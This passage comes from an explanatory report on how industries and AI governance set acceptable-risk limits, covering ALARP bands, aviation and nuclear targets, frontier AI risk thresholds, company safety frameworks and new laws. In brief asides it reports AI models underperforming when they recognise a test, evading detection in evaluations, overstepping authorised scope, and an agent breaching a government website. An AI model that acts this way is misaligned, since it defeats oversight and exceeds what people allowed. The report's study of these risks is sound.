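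Most British safety law now uses the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say ALARP, as low as reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the two as the same test in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The 1949 ruling didn't say how large a disproportion has to be to count as gross, or whether some risks are too high however much it would cost to reduce them.

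### The three British bands

After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), which divides risks into three bands. Above an upper limit, a risk is intolerable and the activity must not go ahead. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable. Between the limits, the risk must be made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

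| Limit | Yearly risk of death | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | About the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

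The workers' limit matches the level of risk that people already tolerated. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers were close to it, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots were above it. The limit is high enough that someone who works at it for 40 years has about a 1 in 25 chance of being killed by the job.

The factor of ten between workers and the public is a judgement, and Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a stricter public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could achieve it. Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on who counts as a worker. If 100 people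 each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, a plant could reach Barnes's average by counting 400 office staff who face no risk, without making anyone safer.

These bands cover the risk to one person, so they don't settle how often society should accept a disaster that kills many people at once. HSE looked at two precedents. Safety improvements at the industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames, had cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that people could reasonably demand less where they had a choice, as with nuclear power. It also pointed out that the combined risk from a family of reactors matters as well as the risk from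 each one. Twenty reactors that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident have a combined chance of about 1 in 5,000.

HSE later extended the three bands to other industries in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which came out in 2001.

### An ALARP decision with invented numbers

Suppose ten people work near a solvent tank, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of dying in a fire there. That is between the two limits, so the owner must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A gas detector would cost £50,000, last 20 years and halve the risk, which lowers each worker's yearly risk by 1 in 10,000. Over its lifetime the detector would prevent

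10 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.02 deaths

If the owner values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the detector because it costs £10,000 more than that. Under the gross disproportion test, the owner must buy it, because a cost of 1.25 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

The owner could also move the workers to a blast-proof control room for £1.5 million, which would remove 80% of the remaining risk. That would prevent another 0.016 deaths, worth £32,000. The cost is 47 times the benefit, so the owner can refuse. But if the plant were still being designed, putting the control room in a safer place might cost only £60,000, less than twice the benefit, and the owner would probably have to do it. The same remaining risk can therefore be ALARP at an old plant and not at a new one.

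British law doesn't specify where the threshold falls between 1.25 and 47. Fingleton (2025) reports in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of 10 for risks at the top of the ALARP band and 1 for risks at the bottom. He also found the case law inconsistent. In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance called "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. If it is, the owner has a much better argument for not buying the detector.

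HSE generally expects owners to start from established good practice, so an owner whose competitors all have gas detectors could not easily use this calculation to justify going without one. The result also depends on an estimate of the risk. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 5,000, the detector would be worth £200,000, and the workers would be at the edge of the intolerable band.

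### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit comes from a short calculation in the American and European guidance on aircraft systems. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as losing all control of the rudder at a critical moment, and divided the allowance equally among them:

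1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The guidance states that its figure of 100 failure conditions per aircraft is arbitrary. If a new design had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause accidents ten times as often as the regulators intended.

An hourly limit also has to be multiplied by the hours flown to show the risk across a whole fleet. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 15 million hours a year. One failure condition at the limit would then cause an accident about once in 67 years, but 100 such conditions would cause about three accidents every two years.

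The regulators don't rely on the number alone. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. For software, the main aviation standard, DO-178C, requires more thorough checks the more dangerous an error would be. The regulators don't ask for a failure probability for software, since demonstrating one would run into the limits of testing that Butler and Finelli described.

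### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a share of the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

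Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident and about a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The goals therefore work out to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt deaths and 1 in 500,000 for cancer deaths.

It is hard to check a plant directly against these goals, because the number of deaths depends on the wind, the evacuation and how much radioactive material escapes. In 1990 the NRC endorsed a subsidiary target that engineers can calculate from the plant itself: serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A plant exactly at this target still meets the cancer goal if a damaged core has at most a 2% chance of giving an average nearby resident a fatal cancer:

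1/10,000 × 2/100 = 1/500,000

The chance of prompt deaths must not exceed 0.5%. Meeting these conditions depends largely on the containment building around the reactor, so the subsidiary target makes sense only if that layer works. A country with 100 reactors at the target would also have a damaged core about once a century on average, even though the risk to each resident would be tiny.

### Safety integrity levels

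Chemical plants, railways and machine makers often turn an overall limit into a requirement for one safety function, such as an automatic shutdown. The international standard IEC 61508 groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Function that rarely has to act: may fail | Function in constant use: one dangerous failure per |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 times | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
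| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 times | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 times | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 times | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose the solvent tank overheats once in ten years, and its owner will accept a resulting fire at most once in 50,000 years. The safeguards must prevent a fire in all but one of every 5,000 cases. If a relief valve fails one time in 100, the automatic shutdown can be allowed to fail one time in 50, which is SIL 1. Without the valve, the shutdown must fail no more than one time in 5,000, which is SIL 3 and much more expensive. The cheaper option is safe only if the valve and the shutdown don't fail for the same reason.

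Engineers can calculate whether the hardware meets its level from the failure rates of its parts. For software, the standard prescribes methods of design, testing and review, which become stricter at higher levels. "SIL 3 software" therefore means that programmers followed the SIL 3 methods, even if nobody has measured whether the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

### Four ways to justify a limit

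The British limit for workers rests on risks that people accepted in the past. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, made this approach famous in a 1969 article in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He compared the death rates of activities with their benefits and estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. The approach judges which risks are acceptable by what people do instead of what they say, but it assumes that people who live with a risk have agreed to it. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus may never have considered the death rate on the roads acceptable.

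Aviation's limit compares a new system with an existing one. French railways similarly require a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. This kind of limit is probably the easiest to defend in public, since nobody ends up worse off. But it needs a comparable system with a good record, and it can preserve a poor standard if the old system was dangerous.

In the ALARP band, comparing cost with benefit determines how far to reduce risk. This directs money to where it saves the most lives. On its own, however, the comparison sets no upper limit on risk, so large profits could justify a very high risk to a few people. HSE therefore put an intolerable band above the ALARP band.

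The American nuclear goals and a German railway rule both limit added risk to a share of background risk. The German rule starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, which it puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. It allows any one technical system to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. A small share is easy to understand and keeps each source of risk in proportion. But because the rule limits each system separately, someone exposed to 50 such systems could face added risk of two and a half times the background rate.

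### The dispute over very small radiation doses

How far regulators should push radiation doses below the limit has become a political question in Britain and the United States. The answer depends on how much harm very small doses do. Regulators generally assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, so that each millisievert (mSv), the usual unit of dose, adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. Some critics think this overstates the harm at low doses, or that doses below some threshold do no harm.

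On the straight-line assumption, the British limit of 20 mSv a year for workers corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000, the same as HSE's upper limit. The public limit of 1 mSv corresponds to 1 in 20,000. Until 2000, the limits were 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public, according to Hansard (2002).

ONR also sets a much lower level, below which its inspectors don't press for improvements. For people living near a nuclear site, it divided the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million by the risk per millisievert and got 0.02 mSv a year. That is a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight and less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives in a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

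Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, considers this level far too cautious. He argues that ALARP has become a "ratchet" in the British nuclear industry. Companies treat the level as a target, although it was meant only to tell inspectors when to stop. They also prefer an expensive safeguard to an argument with the regulator. In one of his examples, a reactor designer added costly air filters that reduced doses by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he means the limit for the public, the filters lowered a person's yearly risk by about 1 in 200 million. Fingleton adds that delay is also risky, because a country without new reactors burns more gas, but that regulators can't take this into account when they assess a single plant.

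The filter example is persuasive, but it is hard to tell how typical it is because the review doesn't give references for the evidence behind its case studies. The taskforce also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Fingleton's best argument is that the government should define what is tolerable, because this is a judgement about what society values. HSE had a similar view in 1992, when it wrote that such judgements were "not matters for experts alone".

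In March 2026 the government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, and ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how the industry interprets tolerable risk. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, examines how much the reforms may reduce regulatory independence.

In a consultation document that July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the level for people near a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv and telling inspectors not to seek further improvements below it. On the straight-line assumption, 0.1 mSv is a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, five times the old figure. ONR justified the change by citing the doses around existing and modern plants and how accurately people can measure them, not a new estimate of the harm from radiation. In 2006, ONR's targets fell because average doses in the industry had fallen, although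 estimates of the risk had hardly changed. So a number that looks like a scientific finding can rise or fall because of what the industry can achieve. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026, and to update its risk levels once the government's panel has reported.

In the United States, the NRC has proposed going further by dropping the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the international counterpart of ALARP, while keeping its dose limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Plants would instead have to take specified measures that become stricter as doses approach the limits. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the duty in an interview to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit to go "as slow as reasonably achievable" (Federal News Network, 2026, *NRC seeks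 'clarity' in revisiting decades-old radiation policies*).

The comparison shows why companies find the duty vague, but many American states do require drivers to slow below the posted limit in bad conditions. The duty also matters more in the United States than in Britain, because the American limit for workers is still 50 mSv a year. On the straight-line assumption, that dose carries a yearly risk of 1 in 400, more than twice the level HSE calls intolerable. The NRC expects the other rules and industry practice to keep doses low, but if they don't, the limit alone would permit a good deal of harm.

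### When the calculated risk was wrong

A limit protects people only if the calculated risk is close to the real one. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. NASA ultimately lost shuttles on two of 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

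Engineers can also make an error before anyone calculates a probability, when they rate how severe a failure would be. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after a flight-control system acted on false data from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. As a result, neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the rule against a single failure causing a catastrophe applied to it.

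The nuclear record is harder to interpret. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, so if they had all just met the American target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about two cores would have suffered serious damage. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, badly damaged five. If core failures were independent, chance would produce five or more at that rate only about 5% of the time. But one tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima, and chance would produce three or more separate accidents about a third of the time. Most of these reactors also never had to meet the American target. The record therefore can't show that the target is wrong, but Fukushima shows how one cause can throw off a calculation that treats each reactor separately.

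In 1988 HSE estimated the chance that plant failures would cause an uncontrolled release from a nuclear station at about 1 in a million a year. It acknowledged that the true figure could be almost ten times higher, because the calculation left out factors such as human error that nobody could yet quantify.

These calculations work best for parts like relief valves, because thousands of the same design are already in service, engineers have recorded how often they fail, and the physics of springs and corrosion doesn't change. Even then, a mistaken assumption about a pilot or a tsunami can matter more than all the failure data. The company with the database agent replaces its model every six months and has no such record, so using the reasoning behind these limits is much safer than claiming to meet them.

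## How laws and company rules set acceptable risk for AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no failure record comparable to a relief valve's, and some of the harms people fear from it have little or no precedent. Developers and lawmakers still have to decide which models are safe enough to release. Most have settled on limits that are easier to check than a limit on risk.

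### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the limits that a company or regulator could use. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it could cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that costs a given sum. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. A compute threshold is an amount of computing used in training. The AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and classes general-purpose models above it as posing "systemic risk".

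Developers can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, and can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need closer examination. Capabilities are a better guide, though harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether they can get access, and how well their targets defend themselves.

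Only a risk threshold addresses harm directly, and Koessler and colleagues consider it the more principled kind of limit. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They propose that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when deciding whether to release a model. American nuclear regulators similarly backed up a limit on cancer deaths with a target for reactor damage.

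### From a harm limit to a model test

Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion or more. It is worried about criminal groups using the model to break into the networks of large companies. To get from the harm limit to a test of the model, it needs a figure for each step in between. The figures here are invented:

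| Step | Value | How sure the developer can be |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable added chance of a $1 billion attack | 1 in 1,000 a year | This is a value judgement, so no data can confirm it |
| Groups that try to use the model | 20 a year | Very unsure, and intelligence agencies probably know more |
| Share of groups that get past the model's safeguards | 5% | Fairly sure about known tricks, unsure about new ones |
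| Added chance that a group with the model's full help breaks in | p | Testers can estimate it, but only on imitation networks |
| Chance that a break-in costs $1 billion | 2% | Unsure, because few attacks have been that costly |
| Real success rate compared with the test | Half | Very unsure, because hardly anyone can check it |

Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × p × 0.02 = 0.4p to the yearly risk. The added risk stays within 1 in 1,000 only if p is at most 0.25%. With safeguards that stop 95% of the groups, the added risk falls to 0.02p, so p can be as high as 5%. Since success in the test is twice as likely as success in reality, the highest acceptable test scores are 0.5% without safeguards and 10% with them.

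The developer now has two capability thresholds. It can release a model without special safeguards if the model succeeds in less than 0.5% of test attacks. Between 0.5% and 10%, it needs the safeguards, and above 10%, even the safeguards are not enough. By the rule of three, about 30 test attacks without a success would support a rate below 10%, and about 600 would support a rate below 0.5%.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. If 100 groups try instead of 20, the thresholds fall to 0.1% and 2%. If break-ins are also five times as likely to cost $1 billion, the thresholds fall by another factor of five. If the model recognises the test and performs below its ability, its score may greatly understate what criminals could do with it.

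### Why an estimate should inform the decision

A risk threshold is useful even when risk estimates are poor. A company can treat different dangers consistently by applying the same limit of 1 in 1,000 to cyberattacks and biological weapons. If it instead picks capability thresholds by intuition, it may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Writing the limit down in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever the tests found was acceptable.

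A company that can't change the risk limit can still lower its risk estimate. If the developer in the example wants to release a model that succeeds in 20% of test attacks, it only has to assume that ten groups will try instead of 20. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that no one person can skew the total. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the idea and another how much it helps with obtaining the material. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

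For these reasons, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that crosses one might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests. This seems right while the estimates are so uncertain, but a company can always overrule a limit that only informs its decisions, so the approach depends on the capability thresholds being firm.

### What a limit has to specify

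A risk threshold means little unless its author defines what it covers. American regulators used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. Separate limits for AI scenarios also add up, as they do for a family of reactors.

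The limit also needs a baseline, since criminals attacked computers long before they had AI. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the risk that a model adds and stating that risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Whether the baseline should include other companies' models is less clear. If it does, a company could argue that its model adds almost no risk because criminals could use a rival's instead, and the rival could argue the same, so each could behave recklessly because it expects the other to.

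Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. So copying a number from another industry doesn't settle how much risk to accept from AI. Someone still has to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk, how much to spend on reducing it, and how cautious to be when the risk estimate is poor.

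### Article 9(5) of the AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves open how much risk is acceptable for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires that the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't set a numerical limit. Because both requirements apply, a developer can't comply by showing that the risk from each of 40 hazards is small if the combined risk is too large.

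No single figure for acceptable risk would suit all high-risk systems, which range from recruitment software that can unfairly cost people a job to product parts that can injure people. Without a set figure, however, two developers of similar software can choose very different limits and each claim to comply. A regulator who disagrees would have to show that the developer's judgement was unreasonable.

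The EU omnibus law gives developers more time than they expected to work out what the duty means. According to a National Law Review article, the law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### The EU Code of Practice

General-purpose models come under a different part of the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

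Under the Code, a developer decides in advance how to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The developer divides the risk into measurable tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The developer also adds a safety margin, because tests may miss some of the model's abilities, and safeguards may work less well than expected. If the developer doesn't judge the risk acceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

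This is more specific than Article 9(5), since a regulator can check whether a developer has set tiers and kept to them, though the developer still chooses where the tiers begin.

### What OpenAI counts as acceptable

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code and serves as the safety framework that California requires. It covers risks of severe harm, including incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures provide the severity half of a risk threshold. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of several kinds of harm, but its rules for accepting risk don't state a maximum probability.

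Instead, they depend on tiers of capability:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps about as much as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack | It gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | It gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
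| 3 | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat by itself |

When OpenAI assesses weapons risk, it compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is sensible because a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that a rival recently released.

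Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests whether the model performs well enough to suggest that it has reached a new tier. If testers get a certain level of performance even once, OpenAI treats that level as the minimum the model is capable of, since users may later find ways to get more. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold simply because it could not rule this out. This provides a safety margin, because a developer that waited for proof would apply its strictest safeguards only after the danger had arrived.

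If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model unless further safeguards reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It draws on recommendations from its own Safety Advisory Group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts. The company ultimately decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment". Some judgement is unavoidable when tests conflict, but it leaves the company much of the discretion that a limit set in advance is supposed to remove.

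The tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI defines as people being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, are less settled. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except those for AI improving itself. A model reaches Tier 2 partly by being able to evade detection in many kinds of evaluation. Such a model might also be able to hide that it had reached Tier 2, so the developer would need evidence other than its behaviour in tests, or would have to assume that it had. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, and expects monitoring after release to work better there than tests before it.

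### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports").

This shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished model it expected to sell, but not that a capability threshold worked. Overstepping authority is a tendency rather than a capability, and a fairly weak model may do it more often than a strong one. The company with the database agent has the same problem, because testing whether the agent can delete the payment table wouldn't show how often it does so without permission. A limit on that behaviour would have to state how many unauthorised actions are acceptable in a given number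 of tasks, and how serious they may be.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also began with capability thresholds. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it matched particular capabilities with particular safeguards and pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

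The usual argument for such a condition is that a pause by one careful company may only let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose two companies' models each add 1% a year to the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from about 2% to about 1%, so continuing is safer only if the company's presence makes its rival's model much less dangerous, for example by setting a standard the rival has to match. The condition also makes acceptable risk depend on other companies, as in the baseline problem, so each company can cite the others as a reason not to stop.

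In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. One is that Anthropic's new policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. Calvin and Amodei can both be right. Delaying Mythos shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back, but outsiders can no longer predict from its policy when it will.

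Version 3 replaces the pledge with published goals and regular reports on risk. One goal, set on 19 February 2026, was to build an internal method for breaking through the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders Anthropic pays for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Outsiders can check whether a company has met a goal like this, but meeting it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

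Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the remaining risk more directly. It also records that the company has changed its policy again, with new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. The report also covers misalignment, in which a model has goals that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concludes that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, the company considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

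Words like these accurately reflect how little anyone can measure, but readers can't tell from them what level of risk the company is accepting. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 50%, it is at most 2.5%, about six times as high. METR, which tests AI models, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

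### Later moves by Anthropic, and Google DeepMind's rule

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted more time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

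Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by a person, reports that Anthropic has activated part of its scaling policy. It relays the *Financial Times*, so it is weak evidence for what Anthropic did.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he proposes a law that would require it. As Mathur describes the plan, companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block release or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable.

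A law like this would remove the main argument against pausing, because rivals would have to stop too. But Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. When the evidence is uncertain, such a law would be more likely to allow release if the regulator had to prove that a model is dangerous than if the company had to show that the risk is acceptable.

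Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, a model that has reached one of these levels may go on general release only after an internal governance body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. As at OpenAI, the company that profits from a release also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

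### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, makes some of these company rules legally binding. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring a threshold it set for itself. The law covers "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

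*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why SB 53 leaves so much to companies. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but waiting for better evidence could leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the findings in later laws.

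Holding companies to their own promises can produce evidence that nobody outside the companies has today. It also gives a company a reason to promise less, because it is bound only by what it promises. Calvin accuses Anthropic of writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance that lacks binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. OpenAI also keeps two documents. It describes its governance framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements", while its older Preparedness Framework contains practices that may go further.

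New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Singer and colleagues, California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Faster reporting helps the state limit harm that has already begun. Neither state specifies how much risk a company may take before an incident happens.

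### Who should set the limit in Britain

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

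According to SCL, a British association for technology law, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the companies use different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them. The public therefore can't tell from a company's assurance how safe a model is, or whether two companies mean the same thing by "safe".

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would set the limits, the government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator makes sense because the institute currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and companies may be less open with testers who can also punish them. Because of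 that risk, the committee also wants a legal right of access to models.

The power to act before release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once copies have spread widely, the developer can't reliably recall them. A regulator who discovers six months later that the risk was above the limit can stop further official downloads, but not the use of existing copies. The limit for an open-weight model should therefore include a larger safety margin than the limit for a model the developer can switch off.

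Koessler and colleagues also called regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Much of the decision concerns values, such as how much risk to accept in return for new medicines, and companies have no special authority over those. Government agencies may also have better information about attackers, although ministers will find it no easier than companies do to estimate the number of criminal groups or the chance of a billion-dollar attack.

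The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he sets out a core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Read literally, this is a zero-error requirement for one kind of harm, and no developer could prove compliance. The guardrails are more practical. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A regulator could turn that into a test by specifying how quickly staff must be able to stop a model and how often they may fail in trials.

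### Australia's planned duties

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would also regulate frontier AI, after an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
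- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Unlike SB 53, the plan would require companies to let outsiders evaluate their models.

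The duty to manage serious risks will mean little until the government defines "serious". If the word refers only to the severity of the harm, the duty could cover almost any capable model, because someone can usually imagine a way for the model to contribute to a disaster. If it also refers to likelihood, the government or its regulator will have to decide how likely a harm must be to count. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement does not define the term, give a start date or set thresholds for which companies and models the duties would cover.

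## Safety cases and the evidence that a system is safe enough

Once someone has set a limit on risk, someone else has to show that a particular system stays within it. Engineers in nuclear power, military aviation and offshore oil do this with a structured argument called a safety case. Google DeepMind also requires safety cases before it releases some of its models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that proposed the method for AI, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore can't replace the decision about how much risk to accept.

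### From the top claim to the evidence

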